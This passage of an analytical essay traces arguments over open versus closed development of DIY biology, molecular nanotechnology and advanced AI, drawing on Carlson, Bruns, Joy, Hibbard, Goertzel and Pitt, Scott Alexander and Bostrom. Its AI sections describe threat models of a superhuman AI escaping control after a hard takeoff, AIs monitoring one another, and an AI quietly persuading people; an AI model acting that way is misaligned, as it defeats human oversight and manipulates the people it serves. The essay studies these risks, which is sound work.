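Level 2 covers organisms that pose a moderate risk. Most of the work in that row used human cell lines, which don't cause disease themselves but could carry an infection. One person claimed to be working with pit vipers.

These figures make the newspaper stories look exaggerated. Most respondents were learning basic techniques with others, and few were doing work that would worry a safety officer. Their views on oversight were also more mixed than the movement's rebellious image suggests. Some of those who accepted future oversight thought it should apply to organisms and equipment, and others thought hobbyists should face the same rules as professional laboratories.

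The survey can't rule out that someone in the movement was dangerous. Someone with a secret project was unlikely to fill in the form, and people who work alone were less likely to see it. The researchers also had ties to the movement. Vice's *For the most part DIY biologists are not working on creating pandemics* notes that Grushkin had founded Genspace. A founder of DIYbio.org advised on the questions, and Kuiken contributed to the advice service. Their knowledge of the movement surely helped them reach its members, but they also had an interest in its reputation.

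Eireiner ran a second survey from March to November 2021 and received 154 responses, 152 of them usable. In *Extra-institutional science*, she reports that 76% of respondents had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences, and more than half worked or had worked in academia. The movement's main online group had over 5,100 members by 2022, so this sample was proportionally smaller than the first. She does not claim that it represents the whole movement.

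Many of these "amateurs" are trained biologists working in their spare time, which could explain their good behaviour better than openness does. Ikemoto argues in *DIY Bio* that the movement has tacitly followed the norms of institutional science and lacks a robust ethos of its own. If she is right, the community learned its safety habits mostly at universities, and those habits may weaken as people without that training join.

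### Does regulation drive people underground?

Carlson presented openness as the alternative to restriction. Some people in the debate feared that more oversight would make hobbyists hide. National laws differ enough to provide a rough test.

Germany has the strictest rules. A 1990 act allows genetic engineering only in licensed facilities, and people who do it elsewhere risk a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison. The authorities reminded hobbyists of this in January 2017, according to Kolodziejczyk and Malone's *Do-it-yourself biology*. Canada is much more relaxed. Its regulators treat DIY biology as safe until someone shows otherwise, and the public health agency has helped hobbyists with expertise and contacts, although community laboratories must meet the same requirements as academic ones. Britain falls between the two, and the United States has no national system designed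 for hobbyists. In 2017, Singapore was considering licences with ethics and safety tests, according to Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement*.

Regulation and openness can coexist. Germany regulates genetic engineering, but Eireiner describes its DIY biology scene as comparatively vibrant and well connected, with active laboratories in Berlin and Dortmund. Hobbyists can do a lot of biology without altering genes, and those who want to alter them can look for a licensed laboratory. The Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival* describes how the Waag Society in Amsterdam teaches genetics to beginners while working within Europe's licensing rules.

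The decline of Britain's DIY biology movement since about 2016 is only weak evidence for Carlson's view. *DIY biology a risk in the making* links the decline to rules that require people to notify the regulator before they modify any organism, but those rules date from 2014, and the movement peaked two or three years later. Rent and a shortage of money could explain the laboratory closures just as well, since people who run community laboratories everywhere complain of both.

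This shows that a country can require a licence for the riskier work and still have an open community, though it doesn't show how many people are breaking the German law in private. Carlson's warning about black markets is more convincing as an argument against banning the whole activity than against a rule about where people may do part of it.

### Accidents and self-injection

The movement's known mishaps are fairly small, and they give mixed support to the idea that openness catches mistakes.

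In 2016 a student team in the iGEM competition tried and failed to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because offspring inherit it more often than usual. Because the project was public, other people noticed it, and iGEM extended its safety policy to gene drives and banned their release. Carlson expected an open network to work this way, except that iGEM's organisers could also make and enforce rules. The student behind the project said the controversy had only made him keener to continue.

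In March 2017 German authorities found disease-causing bacteria that resisted several drugs in an American gene-editing kit for home use. The producer had said the kit contained only a harmless strain. Anyone could buy the kit, but home users have no easy way to tell one bacterium from another, and it took a government laboratory to find the contamination.

A different kind of near miss began in 2013, when a group in California raised almost $500,000 on Kickstarter to develop a glowing plant and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Grushkin and colleagues explain that the method of inserting the genes put the seeds outside federal oversight, so people could have planted them anywhere in the country. Kickstarter later barred projects from offering genetically modified organisms as rewards. The developers gave up in 2017 because they couldn't get the plant to glow properly, and this technical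 failure did more than regulation to prevent the seeds from being planted.

Around the same time, a few biohackers began to experiment on themselves in public. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself at a conference in San Francisco with DNA meant to make his muscles grow. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a startup called Ascendance Biomedical, injected his thigh with an untested herpes treatment on stage in Austin, Texas, in an event streamed live on Facebook. He later called the injection a political statement, according to Kolodziejczyk and Malone.

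The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in November 2017 with a notice that it is illegal to sell gene therapies, or kits for making them, for people to use on themselves. In 2019 California passed a law requiring sellers of gene therapy kits to warn customers not to use the kits on themselves. Both measures applied to sellers and left people free to inject themselves.

Openness makes dangerous behaviour easier to see, but also easier to copy. Traywick was completely open about the injections, so regulators learned about them as quickly as everyone else. But publicity was the reason for the injections, and the audience came to watch. By February 2018 Zayner regretted his own stunt, and told *The Atlantic* that he had no doubt somebody would eventually get hurt.

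Something similar has happened since with peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of improving their health. *DIY biology a risk in the making* describes buyers who mix unapproved products at home and choose doses based on advice from Reddit and Discord. It reports that the FDA sent more than 50 warning letters to sellers and pharmacies in 2024 and 2025. Thousands of people read these forums, and many of them recommend doses. Carlson expected members of an open network to criticise anyone who threatened the public good, but whether they do depends on what they think is normal.

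### What a clean record can show

No one has traced a major outbreak or a biological attack to a community laboratory or a hobbyist. Supporters cite this record, and it counts against the predictions of imminent disaster that newspapers printed around 2010.

Suppose that hobbyists cause disasters at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is then

*P*(none) = e^(−*rT*).

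The chance of a clean record falls to about 5% when *rT* is 3. DIYbio.org started in 2008, which gives about 18 years of experience, so the clean record makes rates above 3 ÷ 18 per year, or one disaster every six years, look unlikely. But it can't rule out much lower rates. If the true rate were one every 50 years, the chance of 18 clean years would be about 70%. That rate would be terrible for epidemics, even though it would be excellent for burst pipes.

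The calculation also favors the movement because it assumes that the rate stays constant and that somebody would trace a disaster to its source. As tools improve and more people learn to use them, the early years become less useful for predicting later ones. An infection that began in a garage might also go untraced because it looked like any other.

The record doesn't show that openness is why hobbyists have done no great harm. The reason may be that others were watching, that most of them were trained, that their laboratories banned dangerous organisms, or that, as Carlson said in 2010, making something dangerous is hard. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare open groups with closed ones of similar skill. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because neither strict Germany nor the permissive United States has had a known disaster.

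Small accidents would be more informative, since they happen often enough to compare their rates. If open laboratories had fewer spills and infections than closed ones doing the same work, Carlson's case would be much stronger. But home and community laboratories typically have no system for reporting accidents, so very little data exists on their safety.

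## Why did nanotechnology researchers want open development?

Around the time Carlson and Brent asked for money to start an open biology effort, a small group of nanotechnology enthusiasts began to argue that their field should be open too. Their case was harder to make because the machines they worried about didn't exist.

Nanotechnology researchers expected molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom with programmable machines. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested decades earlier that nothing in physics rules it out. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compares genetic engineers to people who train silkworms to make clothes. Molecular manufacturers would instead have a programmable loom, too small to see, that could also handle materials no living thing can.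 Such machines might make medicines or rocket engines cheaply. They might also make weapons in huge numbers, or artificial "diseases" that hide in people's bodies until someone triggers them. The best-known fear was of replicators, machines that copy themselves. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days, a disaster that people came to call "gray goo".

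Drexler at first kept quiet about these dangers. According to Reynolds, he gave that up when he realised that other people could have the same idea, and he later found that Feynman already had. He decided that since nobody could prevent the technology, the responsible course was to steer it. The Foresight Institute, which he chaired, took on that job. Its executive director, Christine Peterson, is credited with coining the term "open source" for software, so the institute's members were already familiar with the idea.

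### Bruns's case for openness

Bryan Bruns, a consulting sociologist, made the fullest argument for open development in *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001). He had posted a draft online in September 2000 and presented the paper as a poster at a Foresight Institute conference that November. He started from three premises that he thought most writers on nanotechnology's risks already accepted: good design could make the technology safe in ordinary use, nobody could keep it secret for long, and people would need defences against nanoweapons.

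The first premise relied on designs that already existed on paper. Engineers could make a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. They could also broadcast the instructions from a separate computer instead of storing them in the machine, so that a stray machine would have no instructions for building anything.

In support of the second premise, Bruns pointed out that the underlying science would be widely known and that spies and rival engineers would get hold of the rest. He concluded that the long-term dangers would be much the same whether the technology was open or closed. That doesn't quite follow, because he also expected development to take decades, and keeping a secret for ten years would give defenders that long to prepare. American physicists kept the plutonium papers out of print for about five years,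 which was long enough to matter in a war.

From these premises he drew four proposals:

- Designers would publish their designs, so that anyone could check that the safety features were there. This is the many-eyes argument, with the extra benefit that regulators and the public could check too.
- Open source licences would require users to follow safety guidelines, and websites would host only software that complied.
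- Open applications would run on a closed and secured core.
- People would work together on "active shields", a kind of artificial immune system against hostile nanomachines, much as programmers share information about computer viruses.

Suppose someone designs a water filter and posts the design online. A neighbour, who can change the design as much as she likes, alters it to fit her tap and sends it to the assembler in her garage. The assembler has a core that she can't change, which checks that the program is authentic and obeys the safety code before the assembler builds anything. The core might also report what the assembler has made.

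This arrangement is sensible, but it weakens the argument for openness. A fault in the core would matter far more than a fault in the filter, and outsiders can't look for faults in a core they aren't allowed to see. The manufacturer could publish the core's code and still prevent owners from altering it. The public could then check the code, but would not have the right to modify it that the Open Source Definition requires.

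Bruns acknowledged that openness might spread information faster and so increase the number of people able to misuse it, and that it might make safety features easier to bypass or remove. He thought it was far too early to know whether the comparison with computer viruses would hold for active shields, and he suggested using both open and closed systems in case it didn't.

### Joy's call to give up the research

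In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up some of this research. He worried about who could use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A news report carried by IATP, an American policy institute, quotes his claim that accidents and abuses were now "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He accepted that giving up research might lead to deaths that better technology could have prevented. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

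Joy and Bruns agreed that the technology would be hard to contain once it existed. Joy concluded that nobody should develop it, whereas Bruns wanted as many responsible people as possible to understand it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a position between them in *Promise and Peril* (2000), replying to Joy that development was inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight.

Reynolds gives four reasons why a ban would fail. Lawmakers would struggle to define the ban, since a narrow one would miss the research that leads to an assembler and a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could hide the work, because they needed only computers and microscopes, and some laboratories built their own microscopes. (Bruns mentions a hobbyist trying to build one for under $100 that could image single atoms.) Officials would have to approve so much research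 in advance that they would slow everyone who obeyed the law. Finally, the ban would have to be perfect, because even a few evaders would end up with a powerful technology that nobody else had.

The last of these objections was a favourite at Foresight. The guidelines that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 already warned that a ban could be 99.99% effective and still fail. If 100,000 people in the world were able to do the work, such a ban would leave

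100,000 × 0.01% = 10 people.

But ten people who have to work in secret, without suppliers, colleagues or new papers, may make no progress. The objection is much more convincing when a government does the evading, as the Soviet Union did when it broke the treaty on biological weapons. It is therefore a weak answer to Joy, who worried mainly about individuals and small groups.

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, argues in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) that a ban would mostly stop responsible groups, who would otherwise build the defences. Offensive machines would then meet no resistance. He proposes banning only replicators that could survive in the wild and regulating everything else according to its danger. Governments already regulate fireworks this way, from highway flares that anyone can buy to explosives that only soldiers may handle.

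His argument depends on the defences working. In late 2000 Joy told Freitas that a shield against replicators seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. Foresight's own experts partly shared this concern. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) admits that a skilled attacker could turn an artificial immune system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease. By 2003 Joy had moved closer to Freitas's position and told *Wired* that people should "give the good guys a head start".

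Giving responsible groups a head start is a different policy from openness, though. Freitas wanted to speed up those groups and slow down the others, which is hard if everyone can download the same designs. Even if Bruns defeated the case for a ban, he still had to show that publishing the work was better than sharing it only among vetted people.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute wanted both openness and restricted access. Its guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, according to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Drexler and Reynolds took part. The participants modelled the guidelines on the rules biologists drew up for engineered DNA in the 1970s, and they hoped researchers would follow the guidelines without a law requiring it.

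Some of the guidelines concern design, such as the rule that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. Under others, which concern access, people, companies and governments that refused to follow responsible principles should, if possible, face a "competitive disadvantage" in obtaining the technology, and only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines should receive the ability to manufacture. Joy attended a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would make carelessness expensive.

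Yet in December 2001 Drexler (2001), in *Nanotechnology*, called openness "the safest strategy" and praised Bruns's paper. As evidence, he cited the passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September, who learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back. He described this as solving the problem "open source style". But the passengers shared news of an attack rather than instructions for carrying one out, so Joy could have agreed that people should hear about attacks quickly and still opposed publishing the design of a replicator. In the same letter, Drexler acknowledged that the guidelines mainly dealt with accidents and that preventing deliberate abuse was the harder problem.

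### Can a licence stop someone who means harm?

Bruns hoped that licences could enforce the guidelines. Under a copyleft condition, anyone who improved a design would have to keep its safety features.

A licence works through the threat of a copyright lawsuit, which won't deter somebody who is planning mass murder. Freitas recounts that the journalist Clive Thompson visited an Austrian programmer who had written a tool for creating computer viruses. The tool displayed a warning that spreading a virus was illegal, and Thompson remarked that he could ignore it.

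The condition might still do some good, because most users aren't planning a crime. It would bind companies with money to lose and careless people who might otherwise switch off a safety feature to save time. Bruns also claimed that it would shape which tools were available. If every popular design included the safeguards, an attacker would have to remove them, and he thought few individuals had the skills to do this across all the technologies involved.

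But only one person needs those skills, because once somebody has removed the safeguards and posted the result, everyone else can copy it. Computer viruses already spread this way. Talented programmers published the code, and teenagers who barely understood it released the viruses. Bruns also assumed that attackers would not have advanced AI to help them. That assumption has turned out to be a poor one, though he admitted that it was debatable whether molecular manufacturing would advance faster than AI.

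So the licence would protect people against negligence, but only the closed core would offer much protection against malice. The safety condition may also mean that the licence isn't open source. The BioBricks Foundation ran into the same conflict when it asked users to avoid harmful uses. Reynolds, who thought open designs would be more robust, noted briefly that openness might clash with other forms of control.

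### Heaven or apocalypse

The futurist Jamais Cascio described both the possible benefits and the dangers of open development in one of four scenarios he wrote for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The scenarios differed in whether central authorities or many separate groups made the rules, and in whether people were cautious or bold with the technology. He called the bold scenario without central control "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse". In the good version, many people know enough to recognise a threat and respond to it, while in the bad version an angry individual can cause destruction anywhere without warning.

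Cascio leaned towards optimism about open development. He thought a badly kept secret was the worst arrangement, because determined criminals would get the leaked designs while the people who might defend against them would not. But he conceded that humanity wouldn't last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could blow up the planet at the press of a button. His optimism therefore depended on how much destruction one person could cause, which nobody could know because the technology didn't exist yet.

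### The argument about patents

The engineer Joshua Pearce called for open source nanotechnology in *Nature* in 2012. He thought that patents were holding back research and that scientists would make faster progress if they could use each other's work freely.

Bruns had argued this too, separately from his case about safety. One of his examples was RasMol, a molecule viewer that Roger Sayle gave away in 1993 with no conditions. More than 15,000 sites used it. Companies then sold their own versions and took Sayle's later improvements without sharing theirs. Sayle came to wish he had used a copyleft licence.

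Patents do little to keep inventions secret, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. Cancelling every nanotechnology patent would let more people use the designs commercially, but it would give terrorists almost no new information. Pearce's argument about patents is therefore compatible with Joy's argument about replicators.

### What became of molecular manufacturing

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In the early 2000s, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that one could never work, partly because atoms would stick to the machine's "fingers". Drexler disagreed, and neither persuaded the other. Most of the money went to nanotechnology that already existed, such as very fine powders and carbon nanotubes. Of the 34 companies in the field that Bruns looked at, 17 made materials and only four had strategies closely related to assemblers. In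 2006 Jacobstein still thought that programmable molecular factories might be more than a decade away. Twenty years later, chemists have made simple molecular motors and switches, but they haven't built anything like a molecular factory.

The open source projects stayed small as well. The mailing list for NanoCAD, a free program for designing molecular machines, had about 45 participants over five years, and Bruns found that none of the similar projects had grown much. With so few people, the many-eyes argument would have been weak even if there had been a machine to inspect.

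Nobody could test the claim about safety without working assemblers, since there were no accidents to count and no attackers to stop. The designs did become safer on paper. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a proposal for desktop factories whose parts would be inert if removed, and said that manufacturers had no need for machines that copy themselves in the wild. Freitas quotes their view that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. Eighteen years of public argument about gray goo may have contributed to that change, but the critics were examining a plan that nobody was trying to misuse.

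## Why did AI researchers want open development, and who disagreed?

Like the supporters of open nanotechnology, who never had a working machine to inspect, AI researchers were arguing about something that didn't exist yet. They had plenty of working programs, many of them public, but the argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, and any more capable system that might follow.

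### Hibbard's case against secrecy

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early case for openness in *Open Source AI* (2008). His main concern was corruption. People rely on experts and officials to act for them, and guard against cheating by making sure they can see what those agents do. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI would be acting for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would be intensely tempted to serve themselves. He therefore wanted them to publish the design.

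Hibbard also used the many-eyes argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early research group on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI and prove mathematically that it would stay friendly to humans. Hibbard replied that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and that the researcher Shane Legg had shown that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in that world. Without a proof, he argued, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even a proof would need outside readers, because mathematicians often find errors in proofs only after publication.

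Hibbard also expected openness to calm the politics of AI, because people would feel that experts they trusted had a part in the decisions. He based this on his experience with Vis5D, a 3D data visualization program he had released as open source in 1989. Its users were generous and helpful, while a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal, and users of a graphics program have few reasons for conflict.

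He accepted that secrecy had arguably helped with nuclear weapons, but his most original argument was that AI is different. Leaders who hold the secret of the bomb have good reasons not to use it, because they would destroy wealth and lose their legitimacy. If they held the secret of superhuman AI, they could use it selfishly every day and grow stronger each time.

That is a good reason to fear a secret monopoly, but it doesn't address the risk that malicious or incompetent people will build an AI from the published design. Hibbard thought well-meaning developers would outcompete them, because democracies had the most resources and because progress would be gradual enough for the public to react. The argument about errors is also weaker now, because a modern AI system's abilities are in its weights, which nobody wrote. Reading its code reveals how it was trained but little about what it will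 do.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compared open and closed routes to AGI. They worked on OpenCog, an open source project to build AGI, and admitted that their preference for openness was an intuition they couldn't prove. They distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and thought that even a well-meaning group could lose control of its secret to a thief, a defector or a government using military force.

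They took the risk of misuse seriously but noticed that terrorists made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. They thought this was because people who join terrorist groups rarely know how to turn published science into working machines. The need for such tacit knowledge offers less protection in software, where people can run a finished program they couldn't have written.

Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely. Some of their nine proposals would suit a closed laboratory just as well, such as giving the system a stable hierarchy of goals. The following ones rely on large numbers of outsiders:

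- Many people would teach the system ethics. OpenCog was learning to control characters in a video game, and human players would reward or scold it there. It would also see how players treated each other.
- Developers would connect the system to the "Global Brain", their name for the internet and everyone who uses it. It could then collect people's views about values, which would help to set its goals.
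- People who disagreed would work through detailed pictures of the future together until they found a position that all sides could accept. The model was a series of meetings that helped South Africa to end apartheid peacefully.
- Many AGIs with similar ethics would watch each other and correct any that went wrong. This works best if they can read each other's thoughts, and OpenCog's design included a translator for the purpose, which nobody had built yet.

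Most of these proposals depend more on wide participation than on published code. A company can let a million players teach its AI while keeping the program secret, and AI companies now routinely train their AI on users' ratings this way.

Another of the nine proposals was to build AGI soon. The reasoning was that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on later, faster ones, leaving more time to work out the ethics. This assumes that early work wouldn't also attract money and rivals to the field, which would speed it up.

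Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community of AGIs would be no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest. They also considered building an "AGI Nanny", which would police the world and block more advanced AI until people were ready for it. They wrote that its builders might have to compete with a hastier team using a copy of the same code. Opponents of openness soon made that possibility their main objection.

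### OpenAI's founding case

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the most prominent laboratory working on AGI. Musk shared this worry. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

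That December they announced a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, posted a copy the same day in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, in which the second phrase ends "as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now omits "safely", and a critic was already quoting the version without it six days after the launch.

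The statement "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish but did not commit them to publishing everything. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Musk said the best defence against misuse was to let as many people as possible have AI, so that no small group had "AI superpower".

Levy asked whether open development would also help someone like Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it.

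This works only if no AI gets far ahead of the others and if the defenders can act in time. Altman's terms also did little to prevent such a lead. He told Levy that anyone who repurposed OpenAI's work wouldn't have to share the result, so a rich company could combine the free research with its own secrets, roughly as Monsanto had done with Jefferson's blue plants.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander was the critic who quoted the shorter statement, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, though the slightest mistake blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, and everyone is dead within a week.

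Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about, because it would be a triumph if anyone could control the first superhuman AI. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes because he knows a badly designed one could escape control, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they are otherwise evenly matched. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes along, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful developer determines how much time there is for testing.

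The argument depends on AI being hard to control, and it is much stronger if there is a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in capability. In Alexander's example, an AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. He pointed out that evolution took about 20 million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, and humans then took only tens of thousands of years to develop nuclear weapons. Brain size seems to be part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and a programmer might be able to enlarge an artificial brain by adding a zero to one line of code. In a hard takeoff, there would be no time for many AIs to balance each other, and tests on the cow-level system would reveal little about its successor.

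Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI progress was slow and control was easy, but even then he saw little need for it. He argued that rivals had overtaken Microsoft despite its dominance, and that a government would break up any company that became too powerful. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a company can gain a great deal of influence without threatening an army, and the government that is supposed to prevent a monopoly might hold one itself.

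The takeoff in his example hasn't happened. AI systems have improved very quickly since 2015, but over years, and with several developers at similar levels. This is closer to what Hibbard expected, although gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a jump later.

Yudkowsky objected to openness for a similar reason. He thought an advanced AI would be dangerous no matter who owned it, unless its designers had solved the problem of controlling it, so giving more people the means to build one would create more chances of failure. His institute had helped to found OpenCog, but according to Goertzel and Pitt it preferred closed development by 2012. In notes from 2017, Yudkowsky listed the ability to keep research secret among the things a responsible AGI project would need. His colleague Nate Soares later objected to the idea of AI as an amplifier of human will. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning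 for AGI and beyond"*, he compared raising everybody's power at once to spoiling a child.

Hibbard had already challenged this position by asking who, if not governments, would enforce strict constraints on AI. He wondered whether Yudkowsky's institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before any government could react. The safety of closed development depends on the people doing it, and outsiders can't easily check on them.

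### "Less open"

At the start of 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent a link to Alexander's essay to Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and asked for his counter-arguments, according to Internal Tech Emails. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted its argument. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and a safe AI was more difficult to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware.

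Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Until then, he thought sharing was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

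So within a month of the launch, two of the founders privately held a much narrower idea of openness than the interviews suggested. The public argument was that sharing the technology would keep people safe, but Sutskever's version required sharing only the benefits, which a closed company can also promise.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued against Alexander that a hard takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had. He argued that the winner of the race would already be using its hardware efficiently, so it could not make a large gain overnight, and that intelligence also requires knowledge, which takes time to collect from the world. He added that larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, which suggests that adding neurons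 gets harder as a brain grows and that Alexander's extra zero wouldn't be so easy to add.

Dr. Amoral's project would therefore be big and hard to hide. Governments could find and stop it if public opinion were overwhelmingly against secret AI.

Hibbard's reply is awkward for OpenAI, even though both wanted openness. He predicted a world with a few large AIs, because an intelligent system earns money that buys more intelligence. If he was right, publishing the research would let the public monitor those few AIs, but it wouldn't give everyone their own. He especially wanted people to notice if an AI was quietly persuading them to buy products or support candidates.

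Hibbard's example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to conceal software that cheated on emissions tests. But engineers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the code, so some of the oversight Hibbard wanted may require only a right to test the product.

### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom examined open AI development in a technical report in 2016 and a journal article the following year. For the near future, he favoured almost any kind of openness, except for things like the code of autonomous weapons. Copying software costs next to nothing, so sharing it spreads the benefits of existing techniques. He was less sure that openness speeds up research. Researchers waste less effort repeating each other's work, but companies invest less if they can't profit from their ideas. His best guess was that one laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress,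 while a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

How people judge the long-term effects depends partly on whose welfare they count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have a strong reason to want superhuman AI early, if it would cure diseases and ageing. For people who give future generations equal weight, a few years' delay matters very little compared with the risk of extinction.

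Bostrom judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems: making AI do what its designers intend, and making sure those who control it use it for the common good.

| What a developer shares | Long-term effects | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Competitors catch up; monopoly becomes less likely | Worrying near the end of a race, less so early on |
| Data | Much the same as code, with added privacy problems; often useful for only one application | Similar to code |
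| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Outsiders can contribute and correct the developer's optimism | Good, if it doesn't reveal much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare and governments can step in, but rivals may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have less reason to fear losing | Generally good |

A developer could thus publish its safety methods and plans while keeping its code private. It could also share everything now and stop later, since today's ideas will have spread by the time they become dangerous. Sutskever also planned to do this. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the rewards of advanced AI.

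He also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain each other. If developers all start from the same public code, their AIs may all have the same flaw. Competition between AIs also would not necessarily protect humans. Early humans competed with each other constantly, but this did not save the other human-like species from extinction.

Openness may not consistently favour either the powerful or the weak. Bostrom offers a deliberately simple model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher comes up with each idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The team is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all of them. For a team of ten with *ry* = 0.1, *q*/*p* is about 6.6. If the work is secret and each group must find three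 ideas for itself, the team's advantage is 6.6³, or roughly 290 to 1. If the first two ideas are public, leaving one to find, the advantage falls to 6.6 to 1. Openness therefore helps the lone researcher when ideas are scarce, but when hardware is scarce it helps whoever can buy the most.

### How openness can shrink the margin for caution

Bostrom's main worry was the race. Suppose that a leading developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, and that once its AI works it needs another 6 months to install and test a safety measure. The time to spare is the lead minus the time the measure takes:

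12 − 6 = 6 months.

The leader can finish the safety work and still launch half a year before its rival is ready. Now suppose that it has published its code and ideas along the way, and that its lead has shrunk to 3 months:

3 − 6 = −3 months.

If the leader does the safety work now, the rival can skip it and launch three months earlier. The leader can skip the work, rush it, or persuade the rival to wait too.

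Persuasion gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, independently of the others, one rival leaves a 10% risk. With ten rivals the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

A safety measure can also reduce an AI's performance rather than delay its development. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that for a while, but one with rivals close behind would probably lose its lead.

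In the same example, openness would help if the leader published only its safety research and outsiders cut the work from 6 months to 4. The lead would stay at 12 months, and the time to spare would rise to 8. If the leader published everything, its lead would fall to 3 months, and outsiders would have to cut the safety work to less than 3 months to leave any time to spare. Some people expect that much help from outsiders, but neither Hibbard nor OpenAI gave evidence for it.

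The example assumes that the leader is Dr. Good. A careless leader would launch at once whether it was 12 months ahead or 3, so the longer lead would not make the launch any safer. This is why Hibbard asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. The case for a closed leader depends on the answer, but outsiders have very little to judge a developer by if it keeps its plans and safety work secret.

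### What still holds when training is expensive

Training a leading AI model now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. Hibbard was right about this, and it weakens Alexander's story as he told it, because a careless individual who downloads the research behind a leading model doesn't have the supercomputer he would need to use it.

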